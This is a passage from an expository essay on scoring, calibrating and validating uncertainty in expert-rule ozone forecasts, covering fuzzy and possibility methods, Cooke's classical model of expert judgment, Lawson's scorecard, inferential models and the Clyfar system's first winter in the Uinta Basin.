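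Probabilities from an expert aren't exact either. In the earlier example, an expert's estimates for snow, an inversion and high ozone combined to give a 13% chance of exceeding the limit. Changing any one of those estimates by 10 percentage points gives a result between 10% and 16%. The expert's errors carry through to the forecast, but using probabilities doesn't require choosing an operator or defuzzifier.

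The operator can matter far more when many uncertain quantities add up. Ceberio, Kosheleva and colleagues, in *Between Dog and Wolf*, consider a sum of *n* estimates, each with an error of about the same size. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the error of the sum grows with √*n*, but with fuzzy numbers and the minimum it grows with *n*. For 100 errors of 1 unit each, the results are 10 and 100. In several cases where they could later determine the true value, the first result was usually too small and the second too large. The choice isn't strictly between probability and fuzzy logic, because fuzzy numbers with bell-shaped curves and the product for "and" also give √*n*. Ceberio and colleagues recommend a formula between the two,

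Δ = (δ₁ᵖ + … + δₙᵖ)^(1/*p*)

where *p* = 2 gives the smaller result and *p* = 1 the larger. For geophysical data, *p* ≈ 1.1 worked best, which makes the error of the sum about 66 units in this example. They found that value by comparing forecasts with outcomes, so a forecaster without outcome data would have to guess it.

### Type-2 fuzzy sets

A membership degree of 0.38 is oddly precise for a word as vague as "deep". To address this, Zadeh proposed the type-2 fuzzy set, in which the membership degree is itself fuzzy. In InformIT's *Frequently Asked Questions About Rule-Based Type-2 Fuzzy Logic Systems*, the engineer Jerry Mendel, its best-known advocate, recommends type-2 fuzzy sets for any application with uncertainty.

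The simplest kind gives each degree as an interval. If the builder knows only that the midpoint of "deep" is between 9 and 11 cm, then snow 9.3 cm deep is "deep" to a degree between 0.23 and 0.55. With the rest of the example unchanged, the center of gravity lies between 55 and 61 ppb. An ordinary, or type-1, system would give a single value, 59 ppb, which doesn't show the builder's doubt about the curve.

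But the limits of the interval are as exact as the 0.38 was, so one could make them fuzzy too, and so on without end. To avoid this, Rapoport and colleagues describe the work of two earlier researchers, who proposed asking the same person repeatedly and using the average answer as an ordinary membership degree. The scatter of the answers then shows how unsure the person is.

Type-2 sets also add parameters. A curve with two possible midpoints and one steepness has three numbers instead of two, so Clyfar's 15 curves would need 45 instead of 30. According to InformIT, a type-2 system can be expected to perform better because designers optimize these extra parameters on training data. Without training data, that reason no longer applies, and the expert has to supply 15 more numbers that nobody can check. InformIT compares the output interval to a confidence interval, but the interval from 55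 to 61 ppb, unlike a 95% confidence interval, has no stated rate at which such intervals contain the true value. It shows how much the forecast depends on one midpoint, which a builder could also find out by running the ordinary system twice.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Experts can find probabilities hard to give, too. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of an expert predicting how many of 10 healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If the expert's median is one, the only lower whole number is zero, but a 5th percentile of zero implies, on a continuous scale, a 1-in-20 chance of a negative number of reefs. Some experts give the same value for two percentiles even after training.

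The Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, the classical model, that tests experts before using their answers. It has supported decisions about nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, describe how it works:

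1. The analyst collects seed questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
2. For each seed question and each question of real interest, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.
3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, or calibration. In the long run, 5% of the true answers should lie below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the 95th percentile. The score is the probability that an accurate expert would miss these shares by at least as much as this one did.
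4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated.
5. The two scores multiplied together determine each expert's weight. Experts with an accuracy score below a cutoff, typically 5%, can get no weight at all.
6. The analyst averages the experts' distributions for the questions of interest, using these weights.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first, five true answers fall in each of the two middle ranges, for an accuracy score of 0.55. For the second, two fall below the lowest percentile and three above the highest, for a score of 0.014. Even if the second expert's distributions are twice as informative, the first gets about 95% of the weight, or all of it with the 5% cutoff. So confident experts can't gain much influence by giving narrow ranges that are often wrong.

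*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 5%. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a probability from a single expert, as the forecaster in the new valley might.

Combining experts' estimates helps, and averaging their whole distributions works better than averaging their medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those from combining distributions weighted by the experts' performance, and 1.46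 times as large as those from weighting the distributions equally.

It is harder to show that the weights improve the forecasts, because weights based on a set of questions will do well on those same questions. The usual check is cross-validation. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to set the weights on eight questions and test them on the other two. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their average accuracy score was slightly lower (0.43 compared with 0.54, where a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5), but their distributions were narrower.

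Earlier results were less clear. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, counted 26 wins in 33 studies but also describe a first analysis by Robert Clemen that found only 9 in 14, too few to rule out chance. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, the weights of seven experts swung between 0 and 1 depending on which seed questions the analysts left out.

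Cooke and colleagues also shuffled the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times. If differences in performance were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies. It did in 20, which is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty. Cooke helped write all these evaluations except Clemen's, but the data are public. All the evaluations use only seed questions, so users must assume that skill carries over to the questions of interest.

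### Official guidance

Official bodies mostly ask experts for probabilities. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance on expert elicitation describes three procedures, all of which produce probability distributions. The first is Cooke's method. In the second, the Sheffield method, experts discuss their judgments and agree on one distribution. In the third, a form of the Delphi method, they revise their answers over several rounds without meeting. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compares the first two using the same experts, three consultants who estimated five quantities for a clinical trial and answered ten seed questions. Two of them had helped write the trial's funding application, which shows how hard it can be to find experts without a stake in the result.

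The Authority's 2018 guidance on uncertainty recommends expressing as much of the overall uncertainty as possible using probability. Experts who can't justify a single number may give a range, such as 66–90%, which the guidance labels "likely". Allowing ranges answers part of the possibility theorists' complaint about false precision without using membership functions. Colson and Cooke quote a US National Academy of Sciences report on the cost of carbon emissions, which states that weighting experts by their performance usually does better than a simple average.

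### Whether fuzzy rules could pass the same test

Vladik Kreinovich, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at El Paso, and colleagues propose a similar test for membership functions. *Somewhat Surprisingly, (Subjective) Fuzzy Technique Can Help to Better Combine Measurement Results*, by Winnewisser, Beer and colleagues, treats an expert as a measuring instrument. Engineers calibrate an instrument by comparing its readings with those of a much more accurate one, and they can calibrate an expert's estimates the same way.

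Suppose an expert describes a quantity as "40 to 100, most likely 60" and draws a triangular membership function. Values with a membership degree of at least 0.5 run from 50 to 80. The expert does the same for 20 quantities with measured values, and 14 of those values fall within the expert's 0.5 ranges. The analyst then assigns a probability of 70% to this expert's later 0.5 ranges. By repeating the count for other degrees and assuming that the probability density is equal at both ends of each range, the analyst can derive a full probability distribution. With only 20 cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for that 70% runs from about 46% to 88%.

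Like Cooke's method, this one is attractive because the measured quantities don't have to come from the valley without records. But it tests an expert's curves for unknown quantities, not the curve for "deep" or the rule that connects snow with ozone. To test rules, an analyst would need an expert to write them for other valleys, then run them on past weather and compare the output with ozone readings the expert hadn't seen. Few valleys have winter ozone records, and specialists probably know most of those records already. The analyst would also have to rescale output like Clyfar's before comparing it. On the day near the tipping point, no ozone reading had a possibility above 0.39, so without rescaling, the range for 0.5 would be empty and any measured value would count as a miss.

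Testing the same experts on percentiles would be easier but wouldn't settle the matter. Hanea and Nane advise asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who judged single quantities better tended to judge the dependence between quantities worse. Fuzzy rules describe dependence, so an expert who gives excellent percentiles for snow and for ozone could still write poor rules connecting them.

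## How a possibility forecast can be scored and calibrated

Questions with known answers can show whether an expert's ranges are too narrow, but a forecast service also has to check the numbers it issues. Suppose a forecaster gives ozone over the limit a possibility of 0.7 in each of ten separate weeks. If ozone never passes the limit, the forecaster can say that it was possible but didn't happen, and if it passes the limit every time, the forecaster can say that it was fairly possible. Lawson explains that a possibility of 0.7 isn't a long-run frequency of 70%, but doesn't offer another frequency instead. A critic can therefore object that no run of outcomes could count against the 0.7, whereas either of these runs would count against a probability of 70%.

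If an outcome was given a possibility of 0, a single occurrence should refute the forecast. But if a system's rules only collect support for outcomes, a 0 means that no rule supported the outcome, so its occurrence shows only that the rules were incomplete.

Lawson conceded in 2024 that possibility forecasts still lacked a method of evaluation. A program that tunes Clyfar's curves needs one, because it must have some measure of error to reduce. As a starting point, Lawson suggested that a forecast carries more information when its curve is tall and narrow, its necessity is high and the event is hard to predict. But height, narrowness and necessity measure only how confident the forecast is, not whether it is correct.

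### Lawson's scorecard

In 2026, Lawson proposed a five-number scorecard that compares each forecast with what happened. In one example, a thunderstorm forecast assigns possibilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 to the six risk categories, from none to high. The fourth category, enhanced risk, then occurs. Dividing each possibility by the largest, 0.6, gives 0.08, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 0.17 and 0. Four of the five numbers are calculated from these rescaled values.

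| Number | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of truth | Rescaled possibility of the category that occurred | 1 |
| Diffuseness | Average of all the rescaled possibilities | 0.375 |
| Support margin | Depth of truth minus diffuseness | 0.625 |
| Ignorance | 1 minus the original peak | 0.4 |
| Conditional necessity of the truth | 1 minus the highest rescaled possibility among the other categories | 0.33 |

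If slight risk had occurred instead, the depth of truth would have been 0.67, the support margin 0.29 and the conditional necessity 0. If high risk had occurred, the depth would have been 0 and the margin −0.375.

Lawson uses several measures because forecasts can fail in different ways. In one invented case, a hedged forecast peaks at 0.55 on the right category, giving a support margin of 0.56 and an ignorance of 0.45. In another, the forecast assigns a possibility of 0.85 to "none" and 0 to moderate risk, but moderate risk occurs. The margin is −0.20 and the ignorance only 0.15, so the forecast was confident and wrong. Lawson also counts hits and false alarms for the leading category. These counts are familiar to weather forecasters but don't distinguish a hedged success from a confident one.

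A possibility forecast can therefore score badly against outcomes, which answers part of the objection. But the scorecard doesn't show whether a possibility of 0.7 should have been 0.5 or 0.9. It also doesn't compare the ignorance number with the outcome, since a single day can't show how much the system should have known. Lawson suggests an indirect check over many days, which tests whether forecasts with high ignorance have lower support margins. If they don't, the ignorance number may carry no information, in which case rescaling it away loses nothing. Clyfar could well fail this check, because its ignorance mostly reflects inputs that fall between two categories.

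Lawson demonstrates the scorecard on 800 days of synthetic data. A program drew each day's true category from approximate US frequencies, then picked the forecast's leading category, with an 82% chance of being right when the true category was "none" and 18% when it was "high". It also drew a value for ignorance, which averaged about 0.06 for "none" and 0.52 for "high". The program therefore built in the link between ignorance and error that a real system would have to demonstrate. The 800 days represent about eight seasons of active weather but include only about six high-risk days, so a real test of the rarest category would take decades. The examples also treat the Storm Prediction Center's own outlook as the truth, so a real trial set up that way would measure agreement with the Center's forecasters rather than with the storms that occurred.

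Lawson leaves open whether the scorecard is proper, as the Brier score is. The defense offered is that the five numbers pull against one another, so that forecasters generally can't improve one while holding the rest fixed. The support margin by itself is not proper, however. With six categories, a forecaster who gives category *c* a probability of *p*(*c*) and a rescaled possibility of *π′*(*c*) expects a margin of

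sum over all categories *c* of (*p*(*c*) − 1/6) · *π′*(*c*)

A forecaster maximizes the expected margin by assigning a possibility of 1 to every category with a probability above 1/6 and 0 to every category below it. The category frequencies in the synthetic data are 60%, 18%, 12%, 6%, 3.2% and 0.8%, so the best report calls "none" and "marginal" fully possible and rules out the more severe categories, even though they occur on 22% of days. Its expected margin is 0.45. A more careful forecaster could add each category's frequency to those of all rarer categories, giving possibilities of 1, 0.4, 0.22, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.008. These are correct upper bounds, but their expected margin is only 0.41.

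Lawson argues against giving every category a small minimum possibility to avoid a depth of 0. The minimum raises diffuseness on every forecast and helps only on rare misses, so on balance it lowers the margin. But this means that forecasters can improve their margin by declaring rare events impossible, which an operator worried about the worst case wouldn't want.

### Converting possibilities to probabilities

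Lawson also converts possibilities to probabilities so that ordinary scores apply. The conversion sets aside a share for an extra outcome called ignorance, equal to 1 minus the peak. It then divides the rest among the categories in proportion to their possibilities. If *m* is the peak, category *i* gets

*pᵢ* = *m* · *πᵢ* / (sum of all the possibilities)

In the thunderstorm example, the peak is 0.6 and the possibilities add up to 1.35, so enhanced risk gets 0.6 × 0.6/1.35 = 0.267. The other categories get 0.022, 0.089, 0.178, 0.044 and 0, and the ignorance outcome gets 0.4.

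The score is the surprise, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the converted probability of what happened. Lower is better, and each halving of *p* adds one bit. Enhanced risk occurred, so the surprise is −log₂ 0.267 = 1.91 bits. A forecast based on long-run frequencies would have given enhanced risk 6%, for a surprise of 4.06 bits, so the possibility forecast gained 2.15 bits of information over that baseline. Plain rescaling, without the ignorance share, would have given enhanced risk 0.6/1.35 = 0.444, for a surprise of 1.17 bits.

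An outcome with possibility 0 would have infinite surprise if it occurred, so Lawson raises its converted probability to 0.01. This makes the surprise 6.64 bits, but a minimum of 0.001 would make it 9.97 bits, so the penalty for the worst kind of error depends on an arbitrary choice. In the invented example where moderate risk occurred despite a possibility of 0, the forecast scored worse than the long-run frequencies under either minimum.

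Lawson describes the difference of 0.74 bits between the two conversions as the cost of ignoring admitted uncertainty, and objects that plain rescaling rewards a system for confidence it never claimed. But because a lower surprise is better, it is the forecaster who admits uncertainty who pays the 0.74 bits, which is a reason not to admit any. If *qᵢ* is the probability from plain rescaling, the converted probability is *m* · *qᵢ*, and its surprise is

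−log₂(*m* · *qᵢ*) = −log₂ *qᵢ* − log₂ *m*

The last term is the penalty for ignorance, which is the same for every outcome. A forecaster can remove it by multiplying all the possibilities by the same factor until the peak reaches 1, which leaves every *qᵢ* unchanged. This reduces the penalty by 0.74 bits in the example and by a full bit when the ignorance is 0.5. On Clyfar's day near the tipping point, when the peak was 0.39, the reduction would be 1.36 bits. A forecaster therefore scores better on every outcome by declaring no ignorance, except that the original and rescaled forecasts tie when both fall below the minimum of 0.01.

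The logarithmic score is proper, as Lawson notes, meaning that it encourages forecasters to state their real probability for each outcome. This makes the problem worse here, because ignorance has a real probability of 0, since one of the six storm categories always occurs. Lawson recognizes that the conversion assumes this and lists how to evaluate ignorance as an open question. Until someone answers that question, tuning Clyfar on the converted score would raise its peaks to 1 whether or not the weather fitted the rules.

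One fix would be to divide the ignorance share among the real categories according to their long-run frequencies. Enhanced risk would then get 0.267 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.291, for a surprise of 1.78 bits, compared with 1.17 bits if the forecaster had declared no ignorance. But if no storms came, the forecaster who declared ignorance would have given "none" 0.022 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.262, for a surprise of 1.93 bits, compared with 4.75 bits for the one who didn't. Declaring ignorance would therefore increase the surprise when the rules were right and reduce it when they were wrong, so the best amount to declare would depend on how far the forecaster trusted the rules. However, this method wouldn't work in a valley with no ozone record, because there would be no long-run frequencies to use. It would also produce an ordinary probability forecast, in which the user could no longer see the ignorance separately.

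### Why no ordinary score works for bounds

Instead of converting, possibility theorists could ask for a score that grades the lower and upper bounds directly. Lindley's theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns forecasts with one number per event. But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; full paper 2012) that no real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities can be strictly proper, which would require an honest report to always do better than any other.

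Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, treat a forecaster's belief as a set of probability distributions. A score is proper in their sense if an honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the set. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about next week's ozone honestly reports a probability of 0 to 1 that it will pass the limit. One distribution in the set makes ozone certain to pass, so if it does pass, "0 to 1" must score at least as well as "certain to pass". But if the score must also make honesty strictly better for a second forecaster, who is certain ozone will pass, then "certain to pass" must score higher than "0 to 1" on that same outcome. No score can meet both requirements. Singh and colleagues prove that even without the requirement that honesty be strictly better, the only proper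 scores give every forecast the same result.

Philosophers reached a similar conclusion about beliefs. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) considers a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 5% and 95%. Defenders of imprecise belief say a rational person should adopt that whole range instead of settling on 50%. Schoenfield asks whether the range could be more accurate than a single probability. Suppose accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and changes smoothly with the probability. If the coin lands heads, accuracy takes every value from 0 to 1 as the probability rises from 0 to 1, so some probability *p* is exactly as accurate as the range.

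If the range were more accurate than *p* when the coin lands tails, it would never do worse than *p* and would sometimes do better, so nobody could have a reason to believe *p*. If it were less accurate, nobody could have a reason to adopt the range. Schoenfield assumes that a good accuracy measure never rules out a reasonable belief in this way. The range and *p* must therefore be equally accurate on tails too, so some single probability is always exactly as accurate as the range.

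If the Brier score is reversed so that higher is better, a probability *p* scores 1 − (1 − *p*)² on heads and 1 − *p*² on tails. The two scores are equal only when *p* is 50%, and both are then 0.75. A measure that treats heads and tails alike must give the range from 5% to 95% the same score on both, so that range has to score 0.75, as does the range from 40% to 60%. Under such a measure, someone who knows that the coin's chance of heads is nearly even scores no better than someone who knows almost nothing about it.

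Schoenfield concludes that accuracy alone can't require anyone to hold imprecise beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general form of the 2012 theorem against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who held both that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational and that beliefs should be imprecise. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* is more favorable to Joyce's position, because some measures of accuracy favor imprecision when combined with some rules for choosing among imprecise options. Possibility theorists can also reply that bounds are useful for reasons other than accuracy. The gas operator, for instance, could see from the bounds that the decision to postpone work depended on an arbitrary choice of density. This is a good reason to publish bounds, but it doesn't show whether the bounds were right.

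### Bringing in the decision-maker

Singh and colleagues avoid the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster with a set of distributions can't rank two reports if some distributions favor one and some the other. A gas operator who receives bounds has the same difficulty and needs a rule for resolving it, such as using the worst case or an average. If the operator announces this rule in advance, the forecaster can use it to compare reports. The operator then pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of what the decision earns.

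Under such a payment, the forecaster never earns less by reporting honestly, but other reports may earn just as much. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of passing the limit is between 0 and 50%, and the operator always uses the worst case. Only the upper bound then affects the decision, so the forecaster would earn the same by reporting exactly 50%. If the operator always used the midpoint, reporting exactly 25% would also earn the same as the honest range. Singh and colleagues prove that no fixed rule that respects every preference shared by all the distributions can avoid this problem.

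They solve this by choosing the rule at random. The operator announces only how likely each rule is and draws one after the forecaster has reported. For a single event, each rule can be a weight that determines where the operator's probability lies between the two reported bounds. Suppose every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the payment works like the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the probability is between 0 and 50% expects an extra penalty of about 0.021 for reporting exactly 25%, and about 0.083 for reporting 0 to 100%. Only the honest report has no extra penalty, because any other report gives the wrong probability for almost every weight.

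This is an advance, but it requires the forecaster to accept the operator's weights when judging the value of each report, and the operator to have a single best action for every probability distribution. An operator who can only postpone or carry on doesn't meet the second condition and will often do the same thing at 30% as at 40%, so the forecaster has little reason to be careful about the difference. Singh and colleagues accept that the older theorems still limit scores without a random element. When Clyfar's raw output peaks below 1, the forecaster also has no set of distributions to report.

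Even where the payment works, it only gives forecasters a reason to report honestly. A forecaster who honestly reports 0 to 50% every week could still be wrong every week.

### Validity: a test that a possibility forecast can fail

If possibility is an upper bound on probability, we can test the ten weekly forecasts of 0.7. An event with a probability of at most 0.7 in each of ten independent weeks has at most a 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% chance of happening in all ten. Ten weeks over the limit would therefore be strong evidence against the forecasts, although ten weeks under it would not, because the lower bound was 0.

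Statisticians have turned this idea into a general test. In *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, Raner (2026) calls a statistical procedure valid if it rarely gives the truth a low possibility. For forecasts, this means that outcomes given a possibility of *a* or less should occur in no more than a fraction *a* of cases, for any value of *a*. To run the test, the forecaster records the possibility that each forecast gave to the actual outcome. This possibility should be 0.1 or lower in at most 10% of cases, 0.2 or lower in at most 20%, and so on.

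The test follows from treating possibility as an upper bound on probability. The possibility of an event is the highest among its outcomes, so if every outcome in a group has a possibility of at most *a*, the group's possibility, and therefore its probability, is also at most *a*. If the true probabilities lie within the bounds every week, the forecasts will pass in the long run. In the invented Basin forecast, low ozone had a possibility of 0.4 and a reading over the limit had a possibility of 0.7. Over 100 weeks with that forecast, there should be no more than about 40 weeks of low ozone, and no more than about 70 that are either low or over the limit.

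Clyfar's raw output fails the calibration test whatever the observed ozone level. On the day near the tipping point, no category had a possibility above 0.39. If every day were like that, the observed category would have a possibility of at most 0.39 in 100% of cases, but the test allows this in only 39%. The forecaster must first raise the highest possibility to 1, either by dividing every possibility by the highest or by adding the difference between 1 and the highest to each.

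The validity test can help choose between those two repairs, which the rules alone couldn't do. In the storm forecast with an ignorance of 0.5, dividing leaves the possibility of enhanced risk at 0, while adding raises it to 0.5. If enhanced risk ever occurs after such a forecast, the divided version has failed, because an outcome with possibility 0 must never occur. If enhanced risk never occurs after many such forecasts, adding was needlessly cautious.

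### How many cases the test needs

Ten cases can be enough to cast serious doubt on possibility forecasts. Suppose an event occurs in four of ten cases where its possibility was at most 0.1. If possibility were a correct upper bound on probability, the chance of four or more events would be at most 1.3%.

Supporting a low bound takes more cases. If an event has a probability of 0.1, the chance that it never occurs in *n* independent cases is 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 cases and 4.7% for 29, so a forecaster needs 29 cases without the event to support "at most 0.1" at 95% confidence. If the event occurs once, the forecaster needs 46 cases. A bound of 0.01 needs 299 cases without the event.

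A season has about 105 forecasting days, or 15 weeks. Days within the same inversion aren't independent, so this estimate counts each week as one case. If half the weeks have a possibility of at most 0.1 for ozone over the limit, collecting 29 cases takes about four winters. That is feasible for the Uinta Basin but doesn't help a new valley in its first year, and a forecaster who changed the curves each summer would have to restart the count each time.

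Forecasts can also pass the overall test while being unreliable in the weeks that matter most to their users. Suppose 50 of 100 weekly forecasts give every outcome possibility 1. In the other 50, outcomes with a possibility of at most 0.1 occur ten times, or in 20% of cases. Over all 100 weeks the share is 10%, so the forecasts pass at that level. If the 50 bad forecasts all came in snowy weeks, they would have misled the operators when snow mattered. The check should therefore be run separately for snowy weeks, although this leaves fewer cases for each test. The definition Raner uses is stricter than the overall test because it requires the guarantee to hold for every possible true value, not only on average.

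### Judging how informative a valid forecast is

A forecast that gives every outcome possibility 1 always passes, because no outcome can have a low possibility, but it is useless. Raner points out that valid procedures range from nearly vacuous to highly informative, so users need a second measure to choose among them. They have to check validity first, because a forecaster can make any forecast look sharper by being overconfident.

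Two valid forecasts are easiest to compare when one never gives any outcome a higher possibility than the other does. That forecast is more informative. But the curves often cross. For example, the triangle for "40 to 100 ppb, most likely 60" gives 70 ppb a possibility of 0.75 and 50 ppb a possibility of 0.5. The expert who named three nested intervals gave both readings a possibility of 0.6, so neither forecast is lower everywhere.

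Raner compares such curves by their expected loss. Each level *a* between 0 and 1 has a penalty, which is the largest penalty among the values with a possibility of at least *a*. The loss is the average of these penalties over all levels, and the expected loss is the average of that loss over the data that a statistical model could produce. If the penalty is the width of the range, the loss is the area under the curve. For the triangle, this is 60/2 = 30. The nested intervals are 10, 35 and 60 ppb wide and have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so their area is also 4 + 14 + 12 = 30. A forecast that gives possibility 1 to everything from 40 to 100 ppb has an area of 60.

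The penalty can also be the distance from the true value, which makes the score depend on the outcome. If ozone reaches 75 ppb, the average worst distance is 25 ppb for the triangle and 27 ppb for the nested intervals. If it reaches 60 ppb, the nested intervals score better, with an average worst distance of 18 ppb against 20 ppb for the triangle. Only an average over many cases can show which expert gives better forecasts.

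The comparison still depends on the choice of scale and penalty. As with Clyfar's percentiles, the area changes if an engineer measures a gas leak on a logarithmic scale. Raner regards this as a change in the question, since the penalty reflects which errors matter to the user, and suggests penalties that don't depend on the scale when there is no natural one. An operator who knows how serious each kind of mistake is can reasonably choose a penalty, but no single score will rank possibility forecasts for everyone.

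### The false confidence theorem

Validity also gives possibility theorists an argument against probability, based on the false confidence theorem that Michael Balch and colleagues proved in 2019. Martin, Singer and Williams (2025) explain in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* that no method of turning data into a probability distribution for an unknown quantity can be reliable for every claim about that quantity. Under mild conditions, there is always some false claim to which the method regularly gives a high probability.

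The problem arises even with a single instrument. Suppose true ozone is 60 ppb, and the instrument's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 ppb. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve of the same width centered on the reading. The claim "true ozone is more than 1 ppb away from 60" is false, yet it gets a probability of at least 92% after every possible reading. This is because the range from 59 to 61 ppb is so narrow that it holds at most 8% of the probability, wherever the curve is centered.

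A valid possibility distribution can't do this. For the false claim to have a necessity of 0.92, every value from 59 to 61 ppb must have a possibility of at most 0.08. The true value is in that range, and a valid distribution gives the true value a possibility that low for at most 8% of readings.

Probabilists can answer that the example is unfairly chosen, because only someone who knew the true value would think to ask about 60 ppb. If true ozone levels vary from case to case in the way the prior describes, very few of them lie between 59 and 61 ppb, and a probability of 92% or more for the claim will be right on average. The theorem's standard is reliability at every fixed true value, which Bayesians never promised. This answer is good when the prior comes from real knowledge, but weaker when the prior is a convenient default, as it usually is without records, or when the narrow range matters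 for its own sake. Balch and colleagues were studying satellite collisions, where the dangerous range is a small region of space. Worse tracking data can spread the estimated positions so widely that the calculated chance of a collision falls, which makes the satellites seem safer.

### Where inferential models get their guarantee

Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu introduced inferential models in 2013 to avoid false confidence. In the version that Martin and colleagues describe, a statistician builds a possibility distribution in two steps. The first ranks every candidate value by how well it explains the data compared with the best candidate. The second asks how often the data would rank a candidate that low if it were true, and uses the answer as its possibility. If *η*(*y*, *θ*) is the ranking of candidate *θ* given the data *y*, then

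π(*θ*) = probability, if *θ* is true, that new data *Y* give *η*(*Y*, *θ*) ≤ *η*(*y*, *θ*)

For example, the Basin went over the limit in 7 of 15 winters, and the candidates are the possible long-run shares of such winters. If the true share were 20%, the results that fit it no better than 7 winters does would be 0 winters and 7 or more. Their combined probability is 0.035 + 0.018 = 0.053, so a share of 20% has a possibility of about 0.05. The same calculation gives a possibility of 0.26 for a share of 30% and 1 for a share of 50%.

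As Martin and colleagues acknowledge, this resembles a p-value, the number statisticians use to test a hypothesis. Raner adds that any nested family of confidence intervals can produce a valid possibility distribution, which brings most of classical statistics into the framework. Possibility theory provides a way to combine the p-values into possibilities for more complicated claims without losing the guarantee.

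The guarantee comes from the second step, which uses a statistical model to calculate how often each result would occur. In the example, the model assumes that winters are independent and all have the same chance of going over the limit. The fall in emissions makes these assumptions doubtful, and if they are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Clyfar has no such step. An activation of 0.39 measures how well the weather fits a rule, and no one has calculated how often elevated ozone would follow an activation that low. The fact that both outputs are called possibility distributions is therefore no reason to think hand-written rules are as reliable as inferential models.

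An inferential model can still use expert knowledge. Martin and colleagues study how to choose the variables in a regression when the analyst knows something in advance, such as that only a few variables matter, but not enough to state a full prior. They express this partial knowledge as a possibility distribution and combine it with the data. The result is reliable for every probability distribution that agrees with both the model and the partial knowledge. An expert on the new valley could contribute in the same way, but the method would still need some ozone readings, and its guarantee would depend on the expert being right.

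In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to output possibilities, but they use labeled examples, which a forecaster without outcome data doesn't have.

A builder could give expert rules a guarantee of their own by using them only for the ranking and letting past cases do the rest. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction. The forecaster collects *n* past cases and notes how much support the rules gave to what happened in each one. If *k* of these numbers are no higher than the support that an outcome has today, its new possibility is

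(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1)

Suppose the forecaster has nine past weeks, and extreme ozone has a support of 0.08, as on the day near the tipping point. If the observed outcome had a support of 0.08 or less in one of those weeks, extreme ozone gets a possibility of 2/10 = 0.2. The new possibilities are valid even if the rules are poor, although poor rules will leave most of them high. The method assumes that the past weeks resemble the coming one and that nobody used them to draw the curves, so the winters used to draw Clyfar's curves are excluded.

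With *n* past cases, the lowest possibility the formula can give is 1/(*n* + 1), so a possibility of 0.1 requires at least nine cases and one of 0.05 requires at least 19. In a valley with no past cases, the formula gives every outcome a possibility of 1.

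## What systems built from expert rules have shown in use

The Bingham Research Center has used Clyfar's fuzzy rules in its ozone forecasts since the winter of 2024–25, and river surveyors have used similar rules since 2010 to estimate errors in their maps. Engineers have also built and tested structures designed with fuzzy and with probabilistic methods. Such cases can show that a method helps people decide or work better. This does not establish that its uncertainty figures are right, because people can make good decisions with figures that are badly wrong.

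### Clyfar's first winter

Clyfar ran intermittently from late December 2024 to March 2025. Lyman and colleagues count 162 runs, which supported the forecasters who wrote the alerts. Each run covered up to 15 days, for a total of more than 2,000 daily forecasts. But ozone passed 70 ppb on only two days that winter, during a single snowy period. A forecast of "under the limit" for every day of a 105-day season would have been right 98% of the time. The winter therefore provided very little evidence about how well Clyfar forecasts high ozone, though the 162 runs are good evidence that it works as software.

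The forecasters saw the first signs of an inversion more than ten days ahead, and Clyfar's output gave advance warning of elevated ozone in late January. It then predicted that the episode would end earlier than it did. The forecasters also found this hard to predict, and had debated whether the snow would last or melt.

One correct warning is stronger evidence that a system works if false alarms were rare. A system with no skill that signaled danger on a third of all days would have had about a one-in-three chance of flagging any given day of the episode. Lyman and colleagues mention some false alarms but don't say how many there were.

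The season exposed two opposite errors in the snow depth. The programming error that gave weight to the Basin's rim overstated the depth, which caused false alarms after the snow on the floor had melted. In the run from sunrise on 28 January, the weather model that supplies Clyfar's inputs was missing snow that was on the ground. Correcting the first error wouldn't have helped with the second, because it could only have lowered the snow depth further.

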